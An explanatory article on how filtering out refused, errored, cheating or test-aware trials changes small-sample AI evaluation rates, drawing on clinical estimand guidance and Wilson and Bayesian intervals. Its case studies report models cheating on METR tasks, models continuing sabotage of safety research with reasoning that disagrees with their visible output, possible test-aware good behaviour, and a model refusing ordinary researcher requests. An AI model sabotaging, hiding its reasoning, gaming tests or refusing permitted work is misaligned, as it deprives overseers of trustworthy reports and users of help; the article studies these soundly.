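# Reliability of small-sample AI evaluation results when trials are removed by filtering

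## Trials, filters and the rate that remains

To evaluate an AI model, evaluators give it a set of questions or tasks, grade its responses and summarize the grades in a number, such as the share of questions it answered correctly or the share of conversations in which it did something harmful. Before computing that number, they often discard results in which the model refused to answer, gave an unreadable answer, cheated, or remarked in its reasoning that it seemed to be taking a test. This makes the sample smaller and can also change the number, because the discarded results are rarely a random subset and two models being compared rarely lose the same ones.

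A trial, the basic unit, is one run of one model on one item, with one recorded outcome. An item is a single prompt, question or task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" in much the same sense, and explains that evaluators run several trials on one item because a model's output varies between runs, so it may fail a task it passed earlier. A variant is one of the models, checkpoints or configurations that an evaluator compares.

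When each outcome is a yes or a no, the result is a rate: the number of events (correct answers, harmful actions, whatever the evaluator is counting) divided by a number of trials. The trouble lies in that second number. A filter is a rule that evaluators apply after the trials have run, and it decides which of them enter the result. Say that n trials started, k of them passed the filter, and x of those k showed the event. The share kept, k/n, is the retention, r for short. Two rates are then available:

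- kept-trials rate = x / k
- all-trials rate = x / n = r × kept-trials rate

The kept-trials rate excludes removed trials, while the all-trials rate counts them as non-events. At a retention of 0.99, it hardly matters which rate a paper reports, but at 0.3 the kept-trials rate is more than three times the all-trials rate.

### From the log to the published figure

Trials can drop out at several points, some of them easy to miss. *Scoring Policy*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes three ways a scorer can record a result in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The scorer can return a verdict, in which case the trial is counted in the denominator. It can raise an error, for instance because of a bug in the scoring code, which leaves the trial without a score. Or it can mark the trial as unscored, typically because the grader is a language model and its verdict was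 unreadable.

The four trials in the worked example produced one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because only the first two trials count in the denominator. Suppose the third trial had instead failed earlier, while the model was still working, and the evaluator had enabled an option that scores such trials on whatever state they reached. If that partial work is scored incorrect, the accuracy is 1/3.

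Inspect's built-in scorers count a trial as wrong if the tested model ignored the requested format, but exclude it if the grader's output was unreadable. That seems fair, since an unreadable grade is no evidence about the tested model. But the exclusion can be missing from the summary. When an item has several trials, Inspect by default averages them first, so an item with one correct trial and one unscored trial gets a perfect 1.0. The summary then lists one scored item and no unscored ones, and only the trial-level scores in the log show the unscored trial.

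Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several recent Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and that the refusal arrives as a normal response rather than an error. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect by default scores such a trial, which typically gets a zero that looks exactly like a real failure. The evaluator can instead treat refusals as errors or have another Claude model answer the declined request. The second option keeps the trial, but some of the behaviour in it then comes from a different model, and Inspect records the switch.

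Rerunning trials that end in errors can also introduce selection bias. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes one setting that tolerates errors in, for example, up to 10% of trials and leaves those trials unscored, and another that reruns them. It warns that if only certain inputs trigger the error, rerunning gives those inputs extra attempts and perhaps a better chance of success.

Evaluators make the final exclusions after the software has finished, when they review the transcripts by hand or scan them with a second language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends this review in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It also recommends checking any scanner against human labels on a representative sample.

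### Why evaluators remove trials

The common reasons are these:

- Refusal: the model declined the item, so there is no attempt to grade.
- Unparseable answer: the scoring program found no answer in the output, and a verdict would measure formatting.
- Technical error: a timeout or a dead container reflects the infrastructure and not the model.
- Incoherent answer: the text is garbled, and a grader who called it good or bad behaviour would be reading a meaning into noise.
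- Cheating: the model exploited a flaw in the test or broke its rules, so its success does not show that it can do the task.
- Verbalised evaluation awareness: the model wrote that it suspected a test, and may have behaved differently for that reason.

Each of these filters is reasonable on its own, but evaluators disagree about whether to use them. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unparseable answers and missing outputs as wrong. This keeps the denominator the same for every model and stops a model from raising its accuracy by abstaining on hard questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, excludes timeouts and unparseable replies. Excluding the unparseable replies makes little difference there, since counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. *Beyond Success Rate*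 (2026) counts refused runs on its hacking tasks as failures and reports the refusal rate separately. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report evaluation awareness alongside the results and discuss its effect. It also notes that a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one.

*WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark of physical plausibility in robotics, uses two policies for unparseable responses in one evaluation. Its accuracy figure counts all of them as wrong. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, counts them as errors if the human label was 1 and ignores them if the label was 0.

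Keeping every trial can also distort results, because some scoring tools produce meaningless scores for refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) gives an example from bias evaluation. One of its tools, HurtLex, is a dictionary of offensive words. The tokenizer split "I can't" into "can" and "t", and the dictionary contained "can", so every refusal scored as offensive. The study measured bias as a ratio of mean scores, with the direction of the finding reversing at 1. On one type of content, including refusals raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Without the faulty dictionary entry, it was 0.77.

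It is also not always clear what a filter has removed. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) asked four models 15,000 Reddit questions, searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, and kept 11,515 questions (76.8%). One of the phrases was "I don't have", which also appears in many ordinary answers, so the filter may well have removed trials in which no model refused.

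The share of trials a filter removes depends as much on the model as on the filtering rule. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excluded refusals and unreadable answers, which removed a negligible 71 of 102,048 trials. In *WorldPhy*, 12.83% of the responses from Qwen3.8-27B were readable, compared with 100% from Qwen3.6-27B. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document classification dataset, found unparseable replies on 9 of 38,377 documents for gpt-oss-20b and on 2,771 for Mistral 7B. Removing them raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by about three points on every prompt, so a comparison of the two models' scores partly reflects the filter's effect on each.

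### One comparison, two verdicts

In an invented comparison, an evaluator runs 100 trials on each of two variants, A and B, and counts how often each misbehaves. A refuses in 20 trials and misbehaves in 8 of the other 80. B refuses in 70 trials and misbehaves in 3 of the other 30.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials started | 100 | 100 |
| Refused, and removed | 20 | 70 |
| Kept | 80 | 30 |
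| Misbehaviour among kept trials | 8 | 3 |
| Retention (r) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Kept-trials rate | 10% | 10% |
| All-trials rate | 8% | 3% |

The variants misbehave at the same rate if the evaluator divides by kept trials, but A's rate is nearly three times B's if the evaluator divides by all trials. Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different quantities, which statisticians call estimands. The first is how often a variant misbehaves when it engages with a request, and the second is how often a request ends in misbehaviour.

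A software setting can determine the choice without anyone noticing. Suppose all the refusals come from a provider's safety classifier and the scorer gives each of them a zero. With Inspect's default, the evaluator gets 8% and 3%. If the evaluator has set refusals to count as errors and let the run continue past errors without scoring them, the same behaviour yields 10% for both.

Refusal gaps as wide as the one between A and B do occur. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, recorded no refusals in 200 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 in 200 calls to Claude Sonnet 5.

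### Less precise, or shifted

Removal can harm a result in two ways. Fewer trials give a less precise estimate. A non-random loss gives a shifted one.

Sampling error limits the precision of an observed rate. It is the chance difference between the rate an evaluator observed and the rate that endless trials under the same conditions would give. A variant with a long-run rate of 10% will produce exactly ten events in a hundred trials only about 13% of the time.

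The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rate and the underlying rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the observed rate and m is the number of independent observations. Ten events in 100 independent trials give a standard error of 3 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate, which here means from about 4% to about 16%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times and drew such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. (With so few events the 95% is itself approximate, and the smaller samples in the example of A and B make matters worse.)

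Statistical power is the probability that a design would detect a true difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%, which Chandrahas (2026) uses in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, when asking how many items are needed to detect a given gap. For many purposes, a hundred trials per variant are far too few. If one variant truly misbehaves in 10% of trials and the other in 20%, the evaluator has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Large benchmarks have the same problem with smaller gaps. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Three is an upper limit, because the models' answers to individual questions were not public and the test therefore had to be conservative.

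More trials reduce random error. If A and B each had 10,000 trials, with the same tendencies to refuse and misbehave, every standard error would shrink to a tenth of its size. The expected rates would still be 10% for both among kept trials, and 8% for A and 3% for B among all trials. But suppose B refuses exactly the requests most likely to lead it into misbehaviour. Its 10% then describes only the tamer requests that remain. A larger sample estimates that rate more precisely, but it is still the wrong rate for the full set of requests. Statisticians call this selection bias, and no number of extra trials under the same filter removes it.

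There is good evidence that trials are lost selectively in practice. The questions that Krishnappa and colleagues filtered out were typically about personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations. In *BioFirewall*, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of 100 items that stood in for toxins and 18 of 100 benign ones. *AMEL* (2026), an experiment on whether earlier messages sway a model's judgments, found that unparseable answers were unevenly spread across the conditions it was comparing. Removing trials for one reason can also skew the count of trials that another filter would have caught. In one set of transcripts in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused in 54.0% of those that contained fresh reasoning about being in a test and in 32.9% of the rest. The paper draws no causal conclusion from the gap, but dropping the test-aware transcripts would lower the refusal rate whatever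 the cause.

Both kinds of damage appear in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The model cheated often. METR's usual method counts cheating runs as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those runs left several of the informative long tasks with no data, raised the estimate to 71 hours and widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

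## What a rate means once trials are removed

METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same runs and differed only in how METR scored cheating, so each has a different estimand. Medicine has the most developed rules for choosing an estimand, because patients in a study often stop taking the drug, switch to another or die before the final measurement. (Medical researchers call a whole study a trial. The medical examples here say "study", to keep "trial" for a single run of a model.)

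The main guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), or E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common technical guidelines for drug regulators. The addendum distinguishes the estimand (the target), the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). Researchers should fix the target first and then pick a method that fits it, but an evaluator who reports whatever accuracy the software prints has let the method determine the target.

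*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) divides an estimand into five parts: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome recorded for each patient, the summary measure, and the handling of events that interfere with treatment or measurement. In an AI evaluation, these correspond to the items, the variants, the recorded outcome, the rate, and the handling of removed trials. The handling of removed trials is the easiest part to leave unstated, and it was the only part that differed between the two verdicts on variants A and B.

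### Patients who leave the plan

ICH calls the interfering events "intercurrent". They happen after treatment starts and affect either what the outcome means or whether it exists. Before E9(R1), researchers mostly handled them with one of two analyses. An intention-to-treat analysis compares patients by their randomly assigned group, whatever they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis keeps only the patients who followed the plan.

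An intention-to-treat analysis measures what happens when doctors prescribe a drug, including to patients who stop taking it. A per-protocol analysis is meant to estimate how well the drug works in people who take it, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment. If a drug has harsh side effects, the patients who stay on it may be the healthier ones, who would have done well anyway. The all-trials rate resembles the intention-to-treat analysis, and the kept-trials rate resembles the per-protocol analysis. The kept-trials rate has the same weakness because it includes only the trials that a particular variant completed.

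ICH replaces this choice with five strategies, and a study can use different ones for different events:

- Treatment policy: use the outcome whether or not the event happened.
- Composite: make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting a patient who stops because of side effects as a failure.
- While on treatment: use only what happened before the event.
- Hypothetical: estimate what the outcome would have been if the event had not happened.
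- Principal stratum: restrict the comparison to patients who would not have the event (or to those who would).

All five strategies have a use in AI evaluation. For example, if an agent works on a task for an hour and then declines to continue, an evaluator can use the while-on-treatment strategy and score the hour's work. The treatment-policy strategy can't be used when the event leaves no outcome to measure, such as when a patient dies before a blood test or a model refuses to give the answer that would be measured for bias.

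Kahan and colleagues' main example of when exclusion is right is FLO-ELA, a study comparing two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some patients never have the operation because they become too ill or recover after being assigned to a group. Neither method can affect them, so including them pulls the measured difference towards zero. Kahan and colleagues therefore want to estimate the effect in patients who would have surgery under either assignment. Leaving out the cancelled operations does this, because the assigned method does not influence whether the surgery goes ahead. A model's refusals rarely meet this condition, because whether the model refuses usually depends on the variant being tested.

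### Failure, safe outcome, exclusion or separate count

Evaluators have at least seven ways to treat a removed trial, and each gives an answer to its own question.

| Treatment of a removed trial | Question |
|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | How often does the variant deliver what the user asked for? |
| Count it as a safe outcome | How often does a request end in harm? |
| Exclude it | How does the variant behave when it engages? |
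| Record it as a third outcome | How do the trials divide between event, no event and refusal? |
| Retry until the model answers | What does the variant do on each item once it gives in? |
| Drop the item for every variant | How do the variants compare on the remaining items? |
| Use only items that all variants would answer | How do the variants differ on requests that none of them refuses? |

Counting removed trials as failures is the natural rule for an exam. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 40. If the evaluator excludes the refusals, the model scores 100%. A second model that answers the same 60 correctly and picks at random from five options on each of the other 40 scores about 68%. *JMed48k* avoids rewarding refusals in this way by scoring non-answers as wrong, which is the right rule whenever a non-answer is as useless to the user as a wrong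 answer.

But the rule rewards guessing, as *JMed48k* shows. It tests each model on 2,579 illustrated questions with and without the images, and takes the drop in accuracy as the contribution of the images. Without the images, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini sometimes declined to answer, citing the missing figure. When the researchers repeated such questions with explicit permission to guess, the models got about 25% right, compared with roughly 20% for random choice, so they had been right that they could not answer. If GPT-5 mini had always guessed instead of declining, its accuracy without images would have been about five points higher, with no gain in knowledge.

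*JMed48k* then computes the contribution of the images in three ways:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when the image is missing | 11.2% | 20.3% |
| Contribution of images, refusals counted as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Contribution of images, refused questions excluded | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Contribution of images, refusals given the guessing accuracy | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

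GPT-5 mini seems to gain slightly more from images than GPT-5 does if refusals count as wrong answers, and clearly less under the other two rules. The third rule is a version of ICH's hypothetical strategy, since it concerns what would have happened if the model had answered. *JMed48k* uses the first rule for its main results and calls it the most conservative. The rule is conservative for an accuracy score, which it can only lower, but not for the gain from images. Refusals lower the accuracy without images, which is subtracted to get the gain, so the first rule gives the largest gain for both models. *JMed48k* says that the other two rules better represent how the models use images.

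Counting a refusal as safe in a safety test, like counting it as wrong in an exam, gives the all-trials rate. But that rate measures harmful answers in a safety test and correct answers in an exam, so refusing improves a safety score and lowers an exam score. The argument for counting refusals as safe is that a refused request hurt nobody. A company estimating how many harmful answers to expect per million requests should include refused requests in the million. But a variant that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and so does one that has merely learned to refuse the style of request in the test. The rate also doesn't measure what happens when users rephrase a refused request and try again.

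The best argument for exclusion is that some refusals contain nothing to measure. "I can't" expresses no bias, factual claim or medical advice, so any score it receives for these comes from the scoring method alone. In the bias study, for example, the dictionary rated every such refusal as offensive. Keeping refusals can also hide a real difference. If two variants refuse the same 70% of requests and misbehave in 20% and 10% of the rest, their rates over all trials are 6% and 3%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to three. Exclusion suits questions about the content of answers, provided that the variants refuse the same items. Otherwise, a variant can improve its rate by refusing only the items it would have done badly on.

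Recording refusals as a third outcome loses the least information, because readers can compute the other rates from the full counts. ICH recommends something similar in medicine. A study that uses the treatment policy strategy can report the effect on symptoms together with the proportion of patients in each group who took extra medication. The drawback is that three shares do not rank the variants. If a new variant has less misbehaviour and more refusals, someone has to decide whether that is an improvement, and a reader who looks only at the misbehaviour column is in effect counting refusals as safe.

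Dropping an item for every variant is clearly right when the fault lies in the item. *JMed48k* dropped 93 questions for all 21 models because the Japanese health ministry had withdrawn them or had not published a single usable answer. No model's behaviour influenced that choice. Dropping an item for every variant because one of them refused it also keeps the comparison balanced, but the most cautious variant's refusals then determine which items all the variants are tested on. Those refusals can remove the items that variant would do worst on, and adding one very cautious model to a leaderboard would change the scores of all the others.

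### A model can face the same item twice

Evaluators can start each run of a model from the same state, with no memory of earlier runs, and test every variant on every item as often as their budget allows. Medical researchers can't return a patient to the starting point after one therapy to try another. This difference limits the comparison with medicine and makes two of the seven treatments more practical for evaluators than they would be for doctors.

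One is retrying until the model answers. Let *e* be the chance that a variant engages with an item, and *q* the chance that it misbehaves once it engages. With many trials on each item, three of the treatments estimate these quantities:

- counting refusals as safe: the average of *e* × *q* over all items
- excluding refusals: the sum of *e* × *q* divided by the sum of *e*
- retrying until the model answers: the average of *q* over all items

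Suppose a model engages with one request 90% of the time and misbehaves in 5% of those cases, and engages with a second request only 10% of the time but misbehaves in half of those cases. If each request is tried equally often, the misbehavior rate is 4.75% over all trials, 9.5% when trials without engagement are excluded, and 27.5% when each trial is retried until the model engages. Exclusion gives the second request little weight because the model seldom engages with it, while retrying gives both requests equal weight.

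Retrying is the right method for studying a persistent user, who can repeat a request as often as they like. However, the resulting rate ignores caution. A variant that refuses 99 times out of 100 gets the same rate as one that complies at once, if they behave alike after that, so the reckless variant looks better than it is. Evaluators also have to limit the number of retries. If they discard an item after ten refusals, a variant that refuses often loses the items it refuses most, and the selection bias returns.

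It also matters whether the retry repeats the request or changes it. *JMed48k* gave the GPT-5 models permission to guess, which was a sensible way to investigate the refusals but measured behaviour under a different prompt. If a variant always refuses an item (*e* = 0), identical retries will never reveal *q*.

Reruns also make it practical to compare variants on the principal stratum, the set of items that every variant would answer. In a medical trial, the equivalent is the set of patients who would complete either treatment. Researchers can't observe who belongs to it, because they see whether a patient stopped taking the drug she was given but not whether she would have stopped taking the alternative. ICH warns against instead comparing the patients who completed each treatment, because these may be different kinds of people. Comparing kept-trials rates has the same problem when variants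 refuse different items.

Evaluators can come much closer to identifying the items that every variant would answer. For example, they can run each variant ten times on every item and keep the items that every variant answered at least nine times. The cutoff is arbitrary, since a model may answer an item on one run and refuse it on the next, but the method relies on observed behaviour, whereas medical researchers would need untestable assumptions.

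The results can contradict both of the simpler rates. Suppose A and B faced the same 100 requests, and the 30 that B answered were all among the 80 that A answered. Both have a kept-trials rate of 10%. If only one of A's eight misbehaviours fell on the 30 shared requests, A's rate there is about 3% and B's is 10%. If six did, A's rate is 20%. The headline figures are the same in both cases. (A real evaluation would need many more trials to tell either gap from chance.)

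Restricting the analysis to requests that neither variant refuses is the fairest way to compare how the variants behave after they engage, because both face the same requests. But these may be the blandest requests in the set, and a variant that is dangerous only on requests the other refuses will look harmless. ICH suggests reporting the proportion of patients in the equivalent stratum when researchers can estimate it, and evaluators could easily report the proportion of requests that neither variant refuses.

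### "No sabotage" from models that often refused

The UK AI Security Institute faced several of these choices when it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research by secretly doing it badly (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks that included helping to reduce a model's self-preservation or its habit of reporting users to the authorities. In some scenarios, that model was the one being tested.

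A second AI model ran the test using a tool called Petri, playing the user and writing the results of the tested model's actions. If the tested model refused or said it might be in a test, the second model could roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach, so one scenario could split into several branches. Souly and colleagues used three summaries: the outcome on the last branch, whether the outcome occurred on any branch, and its average over all branches.

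Imagine a scenario in which the model refuses on two branches and does the work on the third. Its refusal score is 0 on the last branch, 1 on any branch, and 2/3 on average. Each number has its own bias:

- The last branch comes after the evaluator has reacted to what it disliked, so it tends to show fewer refusals and fewer mentions of testing. Souly and colleagues use it to measure how well the evaluator can find a branch free of such mentions, and it suits that purpose.
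- The any-branch score rises with the number of attempts. If an event has a 10% chance on each of three independent branches, it has a 27% chance of appearing at least once. A model that refuses often gets more branches and so more chances to show the event.
- The average removes that advantage but mixes different requests, because the evaluator changes its approach after a rollback.

For sabotage, Souly and colleagues used an automated grader and flagged a scenario if any branch looked suspicious, the strictest of the three choices. The grader flagged a few scenarios, and human reviewers who checked a subset of them found only false alarms. A lenient way of counting branches therefore does not explain the absence of sabotage.

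Refusals are a bigger problem for interpreting the result. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused, especially when the research concerned safety-relevant traits such as self-preservation, which the researchers had chosen because they seemed most likely to provoke unusual behaviour. A model that openly declines a task isn't secretly doing it badly, so a refused branch contains no sabotage by definition. "No sabotage found" is a sound answer to whether any of these scenarios ended in sabotage, but the evidence of what the two models would do if they accepted the work comes from fewer and probably less provocative cases.

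The same wording is more informative for Opus 4.1 because it refused much less often. GPT-5 hardly ever refused, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so they had less chance of noticing a hidden motive.

An open refusal is still much better than covert sabotage because the people in charge can see it and respond, so counting it as a safe outcome is defensible. It is not a success if the aim is a model that helps with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also refused two requests the researchers made in their own work, including one to format text describing the test scenarios. Such refusals are part of ordinary use, which in medicine would be a reason to include them in the main result. Souly and colleagues reported refusals in separate charts, and UK AISI's shorter account, *Investigating models for misalignment*, mentions them directly after the finding of no sabotage. This third-outcome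 approach seems right for these data.

The refusal rate depended on how the test was run. The evaluator was instructed to provoke sabotage without an outright refusal, and this pressure sometimes led it to make harmless tasks sound objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training the model to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. Removing the pressure reduced Sonnet 4.5's refusals and slightly increased those of the early Opus 4.5. In scenarios without a human user, the evaluator had to send at least five reminders to continue before it could roll back, and some models that had refused agreed to continue after two or three. Those trials would have ended as refusals if the evaluator had given up sooner.

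UK AISI's April 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covered 297 scenarios and four newer models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again none of them sabotaged the research unprompted, and this time Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. Because nearly every trial of these two models shows what they do after accepting the task, it hardly matters any more whether refusals are excluded or counted as safe, and the finding of no sabotage is stronger.

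UK AISI presents the drop in refusals as an improvement over earlier models, but it is less certain how much the models themselves changed, because UK AISI had also revised and expanded the test and now ran all the scenarios without a human user. Test awareness also remains a problem even when refusal rates are low. When asked, all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, so their good behaviour may partly result from recognising the test.

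UK AISI also added a test that starts in the middle of a sabotage attempt and checks whether the model continues it. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Among cases where the model continued and the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage, Mythos Preview's reasoning disagreed with its visible output 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 has no such percentage because it never continued the sabotage. The percentages describe different sets of cases, because each model's behaviour determined which of its trials were counted.

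## How removing trials widens the uncertainty

Variants A and B both have a rate of 10% among kept trials, but A's rate comes from 80 trials and B's from 30. Suppose for now that the filter removed trials at random, so that removal makes the rate less precise but does not bias it.

### The square-root rule

If an evaluation starts with n trials and filtering keeps a share r of them, the standard error of the rate p among the kept trials is √(p(1 − p)/(r × n)). This is 1/√r times what it would be with no trials removed, and the confidence interval widens by roughly the same factor.

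| Retention (r) | Interval width, compared with no removal | Trials to start for 100 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 times | 111 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 times | 125 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 200 |
| 0.3 | 1.83 times | 333 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 times | 1,000 |

A filter that removes a tenth of the trials therefore widens the interval by only about 5%, which few readers would notice. At B's retention of 0.3, the interval is 1.8 times as wide, and the standard error is 5.5 percentage points instead of the 3.0 that 100 kept trials would have given.

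The last column gives averages. An evaluator who starts 100 trials and expects to keep 30 will usually keep between 21 and 39, so one who needs at least 30 has to start with more than 100.

Using the all-trials rate doesn't solve this problem, even though its denominator doesn't shrink. B's all-trials rate is 3%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, and its rate after filtering is 10%, with a standard error of 5.5 points. In both cases the standard error is more than half the rate. Both rates come from the same three misbehaviours, and dividing by a larger number adds no information about how often B misbehaves when it engages.

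The formula for the error of the kept-trials rate should use the number of trials kept, but it is easy to use the number started by mistake. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in Markdown text, avoids this by filtering out truncated outputs first and then computing each interval from the number of valid outputs left.

### Where the usual interval breaks down

The interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few observations or the rate is near 0% or 100%. For B's 3 events in 30 trials, the formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 20.7%, even though a rate can't be negative. With no events in 30 trials, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single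 point at 0%, which wrongly implies that misbehaviour is impossible.

The impossible limits are a symptom of a more general fault. The formula estimates the error from the observed rate, so an evaluator who happens to see too few events also gets an interval that is too narrow. If a variant's true misbehavior rate is 10% and the evaluator keeps 30 trials, there is an 18% chance of seeing at most one event, which puts the whole interval below 10%. In rare cases the whole interval lies above 10% instead, so overall the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 81% of the time.

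Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this failure across many success rates and sample sizes. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 datasets in all. They then built intervals by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

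At small sample sizes, the usual interval covered the true rate much less often than it should. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data thousands of times to see how much the average varies, also did poorly. If every observed answer is correct, every answer in each resample is correct too, so the interval again has no width. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to their stated coverage at every size.

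Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual interval suits benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they see no fixed sample size at which it becomes safe. The alternatives are about as easy to compute. Filtering strengthens the case for the alternatives because it can turn a large evaluation into several small ones. For example, a thousand trials spread evenly over ten categories of request, with a retention of 0.3, leave about 30 trials per category.

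### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The statistician Edwin Wilson published his interval in 1927. It answers a slightly different question from the usual one: which true rates would make the observed rate unsurprising? A candidate rate θ passes if the observed rate p lies within z standard errors of it, where the standard error comes from θ and not from p:

|p − θ| ≤ z × √(θ(1 − θ)/k)

Here k is the number of kept trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

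(p + z²/2k ± z × √(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)

For B, p is 0.1 and k is 30. The middle of the interval is (0.1 + 0.064)/1.128, or 14.5%, and the interval extends 11.1 points either side, from 3.5% to 25.6%. The middle is above the observed 10% because the formula pulls it towards 50%, much as if the evaluator had added two events and two non-events to the data. This pull weakens as the sample grows. It keeps the interval between 0% and 100% and prevents it from having zero width.

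The Bayesian method starts by assuming that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the data. After x events in k trials, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + k − x, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many readers wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval the same way.

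For the running example, the methods give these intervals (the first column shows what 100 kept trials with the same rate would have given):

| Method | 10 of 100 | A: 8 of 80 | B: 3 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (normal) | 4.1% to 15.9% | 3.4% to 16.6% | −0.7% to 20.7% |
| Wilson | 5.5% to 17.4% | 5.2% to 18.5% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| Bayesian | 5.6% to 17.5% | 5.2% to 18.5% | 3.6% to 25.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 4.9% to 17.6% | 4.4% to 18.8% | 2.1% to 26.5% |

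The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. For B, every method except the usual one gives an interval that includes true rates as low as 4% and as high as 25%, so a reported rate of 10% is a very imprecise estimate.

The main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues averages over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. This is a weakness because misbehaviour rates in safety tests are mostly near zero, so a method could do well on average but badly at these low rates. They reran the simulation with other sets of true rates, including one concentrated around 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, which is safer than too narrow, and this error shrank quickly as the sample size grew.

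*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) examined the Wilson interval's coverage at individual rates and sample sizes. Coverage was mostly within 2.5 points of the stated 95%, but it fell to 89% with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. The same problem occurs at a true rate of 5%, because the formula treats events and non-events alike. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for computer-use agents and describes its coverage as near the stated level with as few as three runs, which is a little optimistic given these results.

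*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which is closely related to Wilson's and had coverage that never dropped below 92.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested methods on synthetic and real evaluation data, found the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals (the latter is Bayesian) best for yes-or-no outcomes, and chose Wilson. For most evaluations, the choice among these three matters far less than abandoning the usual interval.

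### When no events occur

Safety evaluations often end with no misbehaviour at all, and then the useful number is the highest rate that the data leave plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in k independent trials is (1 − p)^k. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

A hundred clean trials give an upper limit of 3.0%, and thirty give 9.5%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, an approximation known in medicine as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper that urged doctors to report upper limits for complications they had not yet seen.

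Removing trials has a larger effect here than the square-root rule suggests. The limit is roughly proportional to 1/k, so a retention of 0.3 makes it more than three times as high, compared with 1.8 times under the square-root rule. To get the limit below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 kept trials without an event, or about 1,000 started trials at B's retention.

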